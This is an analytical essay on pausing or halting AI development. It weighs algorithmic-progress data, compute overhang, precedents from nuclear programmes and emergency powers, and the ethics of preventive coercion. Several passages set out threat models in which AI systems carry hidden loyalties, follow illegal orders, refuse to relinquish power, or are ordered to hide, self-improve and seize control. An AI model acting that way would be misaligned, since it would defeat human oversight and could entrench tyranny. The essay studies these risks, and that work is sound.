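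How fast rivals catch up matters most if somebody has already built a dangerous AI, because it determines how soon others could build one too. Before that, the pace at which better algorithms bring the first one within reach matters more, and fast catch-up is weaker evidence of that pace. An early halt may therefore last longer than we would expect from the highest catch-up rates.

### Whether a research ban would help

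Under the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty, fewer people would look for better algorithms and nobody would publish the results, so a hidden project would have to make its own discoveries. A limit on training might slow progress even without the research ban, because many improvements help only in large models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The projected gain at 10^23 operations is more than 20,000 times. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale), and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady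 stream of new ideas came from using a couple of old ones at ever larger scale.

That would make a limit on training considerably more useful. But the projection extends five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, and Epoch AI warns against relying too much on one paper. It also notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which it attributes mainly to better data. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the answers of a larger one. An early example kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computation. A halt would deprive hidden projects of better models to distill, but they could still distill existing ones.

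If most progress came from one change of design, a ban could stop nearly all research and still fail because somebody made the one discovery that mattered. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* credits the transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, while another well-known technique made no difference to training. Average rates of progress are therefore a poor guide to how long a halt would be safe. Inspectors might see nothing for eight years, and then a single discovery could leave the limit far too high.

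### The jump when a halt ends

Bostrom fears a rapid advance in AI when a pause ends. That advance would come from improvements in chips and algorithms that had built up but that nobody had been allowed to use, which researchers call a compute overhang.

The computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, effective computation grows about 15-fold a year in an open race. As a rough calculation, suppose that governments ban large training runs for five years but do nothing else. Over that time, algorithms become 243 times as efficient, and the price of computation, which falls by about 30% a year, drops to a sixth. A developer with the same budget could then train a model with about 1,450 times as much effective computation, an increase that would have taken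 about 2.7 years in an open race.

The halt would still have left developers 2.3 years behind where they would have been without it, and given alignment researchers five years to work. But the researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between. If developers had kept buying chips during the halt, the jump at the end would have been larger.

Stopping chip production and restricting research would both slow rival projects. If no new AI chips were made and algorithms improved by only 50% a year, five years would produce a 7.6-fold gain, about as much as nine months of an unrestricted race. Destroying chip factories as well would extend the delay by the time needed to rebuild them, but it would greatly harm everyone who uses their chips for something else.

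Stopping chip production has a drawback, however, because any hidden chips then make up a larger share of the world total. A secret stock of 660,000 H100s would be about 3% of the total if production had stopped at the end of 2025. If legal production continued until the total was ten times as large, the same stock would be only 0.3%, and any AI it produced would face much stronger AI systems built legally. Plan A relies partly on this advantage, while a complete halt has to rely on finding the chips.

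Plan A also addresses the overhang by raising the ceiling on AI gradually, so that each new model is only a little better than the last. This avoids a sudden jump as long as the ceiling keeps rising. But during the long pause at the level of top human experts, chips and algorithms could improve while the ceiling stayed fixed, and the overhang would build up again. Plan A tries to limit this by having most improvements come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a government can shut down a data centre but can't make people forget an algorithm.

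### What happened to nuclear programmes

Governments have tried to hold back rivals' nuclear programmes with both bombs and treaties. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the usual example of a success, but *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, uses interviews and Iraqi documents to argue that the attack had mixed effects. It forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections afterwards ended the programme before Iraq built one.

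Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann looked at the wider history of attacks on nuclear facilities in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) and found that some had delayed the target's programme while others had done little.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Early American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years. The attack had clearly damaged the programme, but it had also made it harder to tell how much was left. Iran restricted international inspections afterwards, and by late 2025 the inspectors could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is most of the way to weapons grade.

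Treaties have generally lasted longer than that, but not by enough to be reassuring. The 2015 agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018. New START, the last of the American and Russian agreements that Alexander cites, ran from 2011 to 2026, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. It therefore had about nine years of inspections, far short of the decades that MIRI's halt might need.

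AI projects, like nuclear programmes, depend on a few large, conspicuous sites, and their experts usually survive an attack and know how to start again. A government that has been bombed has good reason to hide its next attempt. Braut-Hegghammer thinks an attack led Iraq to start a secret military project. If an attack on data centres had the same effect in China or the United States, the new project could be more dangerous than the one it replaced.

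Other differences make AI harder to hold back. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays the same. The United States and China could also answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran did not have. Far more money can be made from AI than from enriched uranium, so companies as well as governments would want to evade the restrictions. And when New START expired, the United States and Russia still had roughly the forces that had deterred each other for decades, whereas the end of an AI halt could restart a race that one side might win permanently.

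AI may be easier to hold back than nuclear weapons in one respect. Iraq could turn to other methods of making bomb material after it lost its reactor, but a country that loses its supply of advanced chips has no good substitute. An attack or embargo that stopped chip production could therefore gain more time than destroying one data centre.

### Pressure from inside

*Shutting down all competing AI projects*, a LessWrong post, argues that the people in charge might still run out of time even if an intervention stopped every rival permanently and without loopholes. Disagreements within their own group would create what the post calls "internal time pressure". The post's original title said that a pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time.

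In the post's main scenario, a group of people with enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that removes the threat from every other project and runs copies of their minds on computers, so they can think for as long as they like. The most recently enhanced members then discover that the process has changed their values, and that the others can vote to exclude them if they find out. They therefore want to launch a superintelligence quickly, while they still have some influence over its goals, and they are clever enough to persuade everyone else. The group knows how to make the superintelligence pursue a chosen goal, but nobody has checked carefully enough whether the goal is good.

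The post also gives a much more ordinary version of this far-fetched story. Suppose the limited AI will permit a launch if two-thirds of voters approve. A large majority supports one proposal, but the minority is growing every year. The majority might decide to launch now, before it loses the vote, even though waiting would be safer for everyone. A coalition of governments could have the same problem if one of them expected to lose an election or become weaker than its partners.

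A commenter objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time isn't a pivotal act, and the author changed the title. That change resolved the terminology, but someone planning an intervention still can't know in advance how long the group will stay united. Choosing the superintelligence's goals before the intervention would help, because people would have less to fight over afterwards, and the post argues for starting that work now for this reason. Finishing only the technical research would not remove the pressure.

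### After alignment is solved

Most of the proposals above assume that rivals would no longer need to be held back once alignment was solved. The LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* questions this. It argues that the first aligned AGIs are likely to follow their owners' orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and obedience is probably easier to build than good values. It also argues that if nobody stops others from getting such systems, the number of owners will grow until one of them orders an AI to hide, improve itself and take over.

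Even a small danger from each owner adds up. If each had a 0.5% chance per year of giving such an order, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 4% with nine owners and about 39% with a hundred. The author thinks the world might survive for a while with a handful of such systems under the control of a few governments, and compares this with the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. But nuclear deterrence works because an attacker expects retaliation, and the author fears that with AI, whoever attacks first will probably win.

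One commenter saw a contradiction in this, arguing that if the first attacker can defeat everyone and prevent new rivals, a well-meaning owner could do the same, and a pivotal act would not be so hard. The author replied that such an act could succeed and still be bloody, so decent people would hesitate while the worst owner went ahead. After the discussion, the author came to expect that the first groups with AGI would attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread, even if it was risky. The author hoped they would instead agree on a worldwide moratorium, uphold it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits.

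The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. If aligned systems can protect computers, power grids and people well enough, as Christiano hopes, many people could own one without disaster. An AI might also refuse an order to take over, as the AIs in Plan A would, but then its developers would have to give it some values of its own as well as making it obedient. If neither defence nor refusal works, an intervention meant to buy time for research would have to continue after alignment was solved, for as long as anyone could misuse aligned systems.

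## Whether emergency power would be given back

Anyone strong enough to hold back every AI project for years could probably also resist removal. Advocates of an intervention mean it to be temporary, and Soares expects a competent group to hand the larger decisions to others. Governments have made similar promises for over two thousand years. About nine in ten national constitutions now contain emergency provisions. All of these provisions let a government suspend part of the constitutional order so that it can restore it, a paradox that *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* describes in its comparison of 351 constitutions.

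### Rome, Germany and India

In the early Roman Republic, a consul could name a dictator to deal with a particular crisis, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator outranked every other magistrate, but he had to step down when he finished the task or after six months, whichever came first. This worked for about three centuries. By tradition, Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army in 458 BC and resigned after about two weeks as dictator. His soldiers were citizens with farms to go back to, and his fellow aristocrats did not want any one of them to stay in power.

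The Roman dictatorship fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC after winning a civil war, without the old time limit. He rewrote the constitution and had hundreds, perhaps thousands, of his opponents killed. He did give up power, and retired within about three years. But his soldiers had depended on him, not the Senate, for their rewards, and other generals could see that a commander with such an army could take power. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life early in 44 BC. A group of senators murdered him a few weeks later, but the Republic never recovered.

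Germany's constitution of 1919 gave its president emergency powers under Article 48. He could suspend basic rights and use the army to restore order, but the Reichstag, the German parliament, could demand that he withdraw any such measure. President Friedrich Ebert used the article often in the early 1920s, and the republic survived. But in July 1930, when the Reichstag voted down a set of emergency budget decrees, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the parliament and reissued the decrees in revised form. In 1932 he issued about 60 emergency decrees, while the Reichstag passed five laws. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germans were already used to government by decree. A month later, after a fire at the Reichstag building, Hindenburg suspended civil liberties until further notice, and they stayed suspended until 1945.

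India's Emergency ended much better. In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, and within two weeks the president declared an emergency on her advice. Her government jailed more than 100,000 people without trial, censored the press, postponed an election and sterilised millions of people, many under pressure. In January 1977 she called an election, which she lost in March. She left office, and the Emergency ended. Historians disagree about why she called it, though one common explanation is that she expected to win. Her successors amended the constitution so that an emergency needs parliament's approval every six months.

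### American emergencies that outlast presidents

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency in the United States ends after one year unless the president renews it. The Act came out of the work of a committee the Senate set up after Senator Charles Mathias discovered that an emergency declared in 1950 for the Korean War was still in force and that the government was using it to fight in Vietnam. In *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, Goitein (2024) told the Senate that renewal was supposed to be the exception but had become the default. Presidents had declared 79 emergencies under the Act, 43 of which were still in effect, and the average length was close to a decade. The oldest is the one Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis. *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (Brennan Center for Justice,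 2026) lists its latest renewal as November 2025.

The National Emergencies Act was meant to let Congress check the president, and at first both houses together could end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes were unconstitutional, and since then Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Congress has also shown little interest in ending emergencies. The Act required it to consider ending each one every six months, which should have meant more than 90 reviews by 2024. Yet before 2019, members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions.

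These figures are less alarming than they sound, because presidents declared 72 of the 79 emergencies mainly to impose economic sanctions on foreigners, and Goitein thinks they generally used their other emergency powers with restraint. They also left office even though their emergencies were still in force. The American record is therefore better evidence that a halt on AI might never end than that its enforcers would become dictators. But the restraint was largely habit, and Diamond (2026) argues in *One Emergency After Another* that Trump has gone further with emergency powers than his predecessors did.

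### Whether emergencies cause democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the study, which the two political scientists described in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), put the increase at 59%. It used ratings by more than 3,000 country experts to identify 54 cases in which a democracy had substantially eroded or broken down, then matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. In that version, when a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse 86% of the time.

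The 75% increase is relative, so its effect depends on the starting risk. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, an emergency would raise that to 3.5%. Over ten years, the chance would rise from about 18% to about 30%. Most democracies would still avoid decline, but an intervention that added 12 percentage points to the chance of a permanent regime would use up much of the risk that the model above allows.

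It is hard to tell how much of the increase the emergencies caused. A war or an attempted coup can lead to an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways. A leader who already wants more power may declare an emergency to get it, and would have found another way otherwise. Turkey is an example of both problems. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs, but he had been putting pressure on judges and journalists for years before that. Allowing for income and inequality does not remove either problem, so the true effect may well be smaller than 75%. This is only slightly reassuring, because people who volunteer to take control of the world's AI projects may also want power more than most people do.

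*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy less through emergency powers than by corroding politics and encouraging governments to build up a repressive state. If that also holds for AI, the declaration of emergency would matter less than the register of chips, the informers and the staff who monitor researchers, which could all outlast it. Governments can also take emergency-style measures without declaring an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government in India has issued so many presidential orders that, together with other quasi-emergency measures, they amount to undeclared rule by decree.

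### What capable AI changes

All these rulers needed other people to cooperate. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, legislators got past the soldiers around parliament and voted against it within three hours. Many of the soldiers had been reluctant to stop them, and Yoon lifted martial law by morning. A ruler also needs officials to carry out decrees and taxpayers to fund the government, and if enough of them refuse, the ruler has to compromise or leave.

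*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that capable AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. It describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. An intervention could contribute to each.

In the first, AI systems are openly loyal to one leader. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AIs that follow his orders even when the orders are illegal. The obvious remedy is to build AIs that refuse to break the law. But such an AI could not be used for an illegal pivotal act, because it would refuse to disable computers in other countries even if its owners thought this necessary. A laboratory planning such an act would have to leave that safeguard out, and anyone who later took over the laboratory would have an AI already willing to break the law on command.

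The second involves secret loyalties, where developers train an AI that appears to serve all its users but works for one person when it matters. If that AI then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army that adopted those systems years later would not know whom they really served. Competing projects offer some protection because they can examine each other's systems, with help from their own AIs. An intervention that closed those projects, or kept the surviving one secret for security reasons, would leave fewer people able to find a hidden loyalty.

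In the third, a few people have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons. Stopping every project except one creates this situation deliberately. A halt that applies to everyone, such as the one MIRI proposes, doesn't create it, although a member that secretly broke the halt might get the same advantage. Plan A is in between because it allows very capable AI but gives two rival governments access to each other's research.

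The historical record is therefore a reasonable guide to a treaty that relies on human inspectors and police, but it probably gives too much reason for optimism about a laboratory or government that enforces its will with capable AI. Indira Gandhi could not have stayed in power indefinitely without the cooperation of millions of Indians, but a general strike might have little effect on a ruler whose machines did the policing and produced most of the wealth.

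AI could also keep a regime from softening after its ruler dies. Many harsh regimes have softened then, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao. A sufficiently capable AI could keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, without relaxing or reinterpreting them, for as long as its hardware lasted.

### Permanent rule and a permanent ban

An intervention could fail to end in two ways. The people who carried it out might keep their power and use it to rule everyone else. Or the halt on AI might go on forever, even with nobody ruling the world, because no one with the authority to lift it ever thought it was safe to do so. Critics often count both as tyranny.

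Rome and Germany are precedents for permanent rule. American emergencies are closer to a precedent for a permanent ban, since nobody seized power and the measures continued because renewing them was easier than ending them. Officials in charge of a halt would also find it easier to extend than to lift, because people would blame them if they lifted it and a catastrophe followed. Bostrom's worry about a pause that never ends is mostly about this kind of repeated extension.

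A permanent ban would leave daily life much as it is now. People would still vote and die of old age, but they would lose whatever an aligned superintelligence might have given them. Ord's estimate of natural existential risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, implies that humanity would last another million years on average if it faced no other dangers. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would make the real figure much lower.

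The model above can include tyranny and a permanent ban as separate outcomes. In its starting case, with five years of protection and a 10% chance that the intervention causes a catastrophe, the intervention is worthwhile if the expected loss from a bad permanent outcome is below about 22% of the value of a good future. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a worthless tyranny and a 20% chance of a permanent ban. If life under the ban is worth half as much as a good future, the expected loss is 15% + 10% = 25%, which is too high. If it is worth 80% as much, the loss is 19%, and the intervention is worthwhile. Someone who mostly wants people now alive to go on living decently might accept the 80% figure, but someone who thinks humanity's main value lies in what it could become over millions of years would choose a figure much closer to zero.

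I expect a purely bureaucratic ban to be less stable than a tyranny. As algorithms improved, officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, and breaking the ban would become more profitable. Sanctions on Iran can continue for decades without becoming harder to administer, but a ban on AI probably could not. It would either collapse or require so much surveillance that it would be hard to distinguish from a tyranny.

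### Whether a lasting tyranny would be better than extinction

Bostrom and Ord use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction or of any other outcome that permanently destroys humanity's potential. One of Ord's examples is a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. If most of what matters is the long future, such a regime would be nearly as great a loss as extinction. It could even be worse than extinction, which at least ends suffering, because a cruel regime with advanced technology could make enormous numbers of people suffer and keep them from dying.

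The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a worldwide totalitarian government would last longer than past ones. Comparing their lives with those in the West led many Soviet citizens and officials to lose faith in their system. People under a world government would have no other country to compare theirs with, and there would be no foreign army to defeat it.

The opposing argument is that tyranny, unlike extinction, leaves survivors who can rebel, persuade a ruler's heirs or wait for a mistake. Every past tyranny has ended or changed. If a world regime had a 10% chance of falling in each century, it would last 1,000 years on average, with about a 0.5% chance of lasting 5,000. A thousand years is an appalling length of time for the people who live through it, but only a millionth of a billion-year future.

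This argument is reassuring only if the chance of the regime falling stays well above zero. If AI reduced that chance to 0.01% per century, the regime would last a million years on average, and the history of human tyrants would no longer be much of a guide. The argument also offers little comfort to people now alive, because almost all of them would spend the rest of their lives under the regime. They might still reasonably prefer living under it to being killed. Most people under most dictatorships have not wanted to die, and a regime that wanted only to stay in power would have no particular reason to make everyone miserable.

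A group that seized power before solving alignment might bring about the extinction it was trying to prevent. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that a human who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AIs with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control them.

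### Expiry dates and criteria fixed in advance

The simplest safeguard is an expiry date on the emergency power. This worked in Rome as long as dictators lacked the means to ignore it. Hitler's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let his government make laws without the Reichstag, was also set to expire after four years. By then the Reichstag contained only his supporters, and it renewed the Act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

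An expiry date doesn't bind someone who can renew the power, and in the American system the president can renew emergency powers alone. Goitein wants emergencies to lapse after 30 days unless Congress approves them, and wants Congress to approve every later renewal, so an emergency would end if Congress did nothing. A June bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), would end each emergency on the earliest of several dates, including any that Congress set by law. An AI halt could use a similar rule, but when the date arrived, alignment might still be unsolved and a rival might be ready to restart. Legislators would then have a good reason to renew the halt, and much the same reason at every later vote. Goertzel's handover clause avoids repeated votes by setting a date 200 years away, but this only postpones the problem.

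Another safeguard is to write down in advance what has to happen before the halt ends. But somebody has to decide whether it has happened, and a government can declare a legal condition met without believing it. American sanctions law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat". President Obama declared one when he imposed sanctions on Venezuela in 2015. When Venezuela's president objected, a White House official explained that the United States did not really believe Venezuela threatened its security, and that the words were just how the government formalised such orders.

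If the people enforcing a halt also judged whether the criteria for ending it had been met, they could prolong it by repeatedly asking for one more test. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the United States government might run a single national project, and recommends that a team separate from the one managing the risks estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. A halt could have a similar team, whose members the enforcers could not appoint or dismiss. The enforcers could still ignore its findings, but they would have to do so openly. The criteria also have to be achievable. Requiring proof that a superintelligence is safe might make a temporary halt permanent, even if everyone acted in good faith.

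### Divided control and outside inspection

If several governments or institutions must agree before anyone can use the enforcement system, no single ruler can easily take it over. But divided control could also prevent the halt from ending. Suppose five governments share control and each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to end the halt. If all five must agree to end it, the chance that it ends is only about 33%. If all five must agree to continue it, the halt almost certainly ends, but one reckless government can end it too early. The voting rule therefore determines whether divided control is more likely to lead to a permanent ban or a return to the race.

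Divided control fails if the parties collude or if one of them controls the others. The political scientist Joep van Lit matched 50 cases of democratic decline with similar countries that had not declined, and found that no single formal institution made as much difference as low political polarisation. A court or legislature is apparently a weak check when its members care more about their side winning than about the rules. The United States and China would be unlikely to collude in a joint tyranny, since each would expect the other to cheat. But a party could seize the data centres it physically controls, which is why Plan A puts each country's data centres within reach of the other's army.

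For a single country, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over important decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. Congress could repeal that authority, and a president might dismiss the members or ignore them. The board would win such a confrontation only if soldiers and engineers obeyed it instead of the president, and capable AI might let the president act without them.

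Outside inspectors could search for secret loyalties and check that the enforcers were using AI only for the agreed purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants staff to have a protected way to raise objections anonymously, with someone else presenting their case. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

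Inspectors can report a violation but cannot make anyone act on it, so inspection is most useful while an outside party still has the power to respond. The government that hosts them can restrict or expel them, as Iran restricted its nuclear inspectors. It can also stop cooperating. The National Emergencies Act requires presidents to report their emergency spending to Congress every six months, but Goitein found that the executive branch apparently stopped doing so more than twenty years ago for most emergencies not based on sanctions law.

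### A system built to surrender control

Engineers could instead design the enforcement technology to end emergency power automatically. An enforcement AI might shut itself down on a set date, or obey only an elected body after the emergency. Chips could carry a lock that expires unless several governments renew it, so the restriction would end if they stopped cooperating.

Anyone who can retrain the AI or replace the locks can cancel a built-in handover of power before it takes effect, including the operators if they keep that ability. Removing the ability from everyone would stop a ruler from cancelling the handover, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake, such as a shutdown while a rival is about to launch something dangerous. The AI might also refuse to hand over power if its developers had failed to align it. They would have to get this behaviour right before the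 intervention, which adds to the alignment work they have to finish early.

Limiting what the system can do seems more reliable. A lock that can only stop large training runs would be of little use for arresting opponents or rigging an election, and if its operators refused to give it up, the result would be a ban rather than a dictatorship. An AI able to find and disable any computer in the world could do far more harm in the wrong hands. Hastings-Woodhouse says that a national project should plan from the start how to use a decisive advantage without violence while letting its adversaries keep their sovereignty. She concedes that this may be impossible, in which case she thinks the project should be willing to prioritize diplomacy.

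## When coercion to prevent a catastrophe is permissible

Even if an intervention would probably work and the people behind it would give up their power afterwards, they might still have no right to carry it out. A good expected result does not by itself entitle anyone to bomb a data centre or close another country's laboratories. The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs and some people wanted it to use that advantage to stop other countries from building them.

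### The atomic monopoly

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the government's scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last no more than three or four years. They thought only international agreements could prevent a dangerous arms race. A March 1946 report, written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, turned this idea into a plan. In June, Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman whom President Truman trusted to defend American interests, presented a tougher version to the United Nations.

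In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech reproduced by Atomic Archive, Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. This would make inspection easier, since anyone else engaged in such activity would obviously be breaking the rules. Baruch thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so he argued that punishment had to be quick and that no great power could be allowed to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the control system was working.

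The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that it proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan failed within weeks. OSTI's *International Control* explains that the United States would not give up its bombs without adequate controls while Soviet troops threatened Europe, and the Soviet Union would not give up its veto.

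In his 1947 essay *Atomic War or Peace*, reprinted by Reader Supported News, Albert Einstein partly blamed the Americans. He complained that they had never renounced using the bomb in the meantime, which frightened the countries they were asking to trust them. But better terms might not have helped. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

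The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a famous opponent of war, argued from 1945 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to bring atomic weapons under international control. He proposed that the West form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join and accept that control, and go to war if it refused. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) lists four conditions he set for such a war: peaceful persuasion had failed, the war could be won without complete exhaustion, the world government would be democratic, and the purpose was a system that made future wars less likely.

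Until 1947 Russell said publicly that the Soviet Union would probably give way. By May 1948 he wrote privately that he did not think it would yield without war, and that war would be worthwhile anyway. Scholars disagree about what to call his policy. Perkins calls it a conditional form of preventive war, while Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, calls it a threat of war meant to prevent war. The name makes little difference to the risk because, as Russell said in 1959, you can't make a threat unless you are prepared to have your bluff called.

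Russell's argument depended on how likely he thought a later, much worse war was. Suppose that an early war would kill a tenth as many people as a later one, and that either an early victory or a Soviet surrender to the threat would prevent the later war. If the chance of a later war was 90%, the threat would save lives on average even if the Soviet Union was certain to refuse. If the chance was only 5%, it would do so only if the Soviet Union was more likely than not to give way.

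No Western government made the threat. The American diplomat George Kennan had warned in 1947 that tactless threats could leave the Soviet leaders unable to yield even when they could see that yielding was sensible. Blitz notes that Russell never seems to have answered him. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. In April 1950 an American strategy paper, NSC-68, rejected preventive war, partly because many people would doubt that such a war was just or that the United States had tried every reasonable way to reach a peaceful settlement. NSC-68 also predicted that a satisfactory international order would be hard to create after such a victory.

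### What the absence of nuclear war proves

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a threat of war turned out not to be necessary to avoid nuclear war over the following eight decades. This is evidence against the view that an arms race was nearly certain to end in nuclear war, but it doesn't show that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year since 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 93%. At 1% a year, it would still have been about 46%, so the record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under one ten times higher. The record is much stronger evidence against a risk of 5% a year, because the chance of avoiding nuclear war until 2026 would then have been only about 2%.

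Historians disagree about how likely a war between the superpowers was, even though they have more evidence than the final outcome. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. One study of near misses put the chance of avoiding a superpower war below 50%, while other scholars think the risk was always very low.

The peace also says little about what would have happened if the West had made the threat. The Soviet Union might have accepted international control, or the war might have been longer and bloodier than Russell expected. (Perkins accepts that in 1945 Russell did not have his facts straight about how winnable it would be.)

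The episode is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that an AI disaster is inevitable unless we act now, but a weaker reason to think that an AI race will end safely. Each superpower held back from nuclear war because it expected the other to retaliate. The threat of retaliation could not reliably stop a company from releasing a misaligned superintelligence by mistake, because the company would not be choosing to cause a catastrophe. If the release killed everyone, nobody would be left to revise their estimate of the risk.

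### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Russell was worried about one technology, while Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks whether humanity will sooner or later invent something that destroys civilisation by default. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed), but a black ball would almost certainly devastate any civilisation that drew it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

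His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of such people, and no punishment would deter them all. A government would have to stop every one of them before they acted.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably stop governments from endangering each other, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

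Changing everyone's motives or stopping all invention seems hopeless to Bostrom, so he concludes that only far stronger policing and global governance would give general protection. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. For dangers from governments, he imagines an institution that could compel any state.

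Bostrom puts the race to build superintelligence in the second group. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Controlling such a race means controlling a few powerful organisations, which would not require everyone to wear a camera. That could change if better algorithms let small groups build a dangerous AI on ordinary computers, which would make AI more like the easy bomb.

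Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says he is giving one consideration in favour of surveillance and global governance, not an overall judgment. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a system that officials kept switched off would be dangerous, because somebody could later turn it on. But he worries that waiting for clear evidence of a black ball would leave too little time to build the system.

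Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because a black ball could remain in the urn after any number of harmless inventions. Intensive surveillance might radicalise otherwise harmless people and so increase the number who want to cause destruction.

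Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis does not by itself support temporary coercion against an AI project. It gives no reason to think that a particular project is a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the hypothesis is true in general, the protection has to last for as long as new inventions keep appearing, unless one of them provides a defence. Advocates of an intervention hope that an aligned superintelligence would provide it. Bostrom also notes that, on his argument, one dominant superpower could impose the solution on everyone else. His argument concerns what would keep civilisation safe and does not settle who would have the right to impose it.

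### Pre-emption and prevention

The ethics of war sets more demanding standards. A pre-emptive attack responds to an imminent enemy attack. A preventive attack responds to a danger that may arise later, and is launched because waiting looks riskier than fighting now. International law gives some support to pre-emption but very little to prevention.

The usual standard for pre-emption comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that such an attack was justified only if the danger was "instant, overwhelming" and left no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Blitz points out that preventive war assumes knowledge of an opponent's future behaviour that the attacker rarely has, and that an attack can create the hostility it was meant to prevent.

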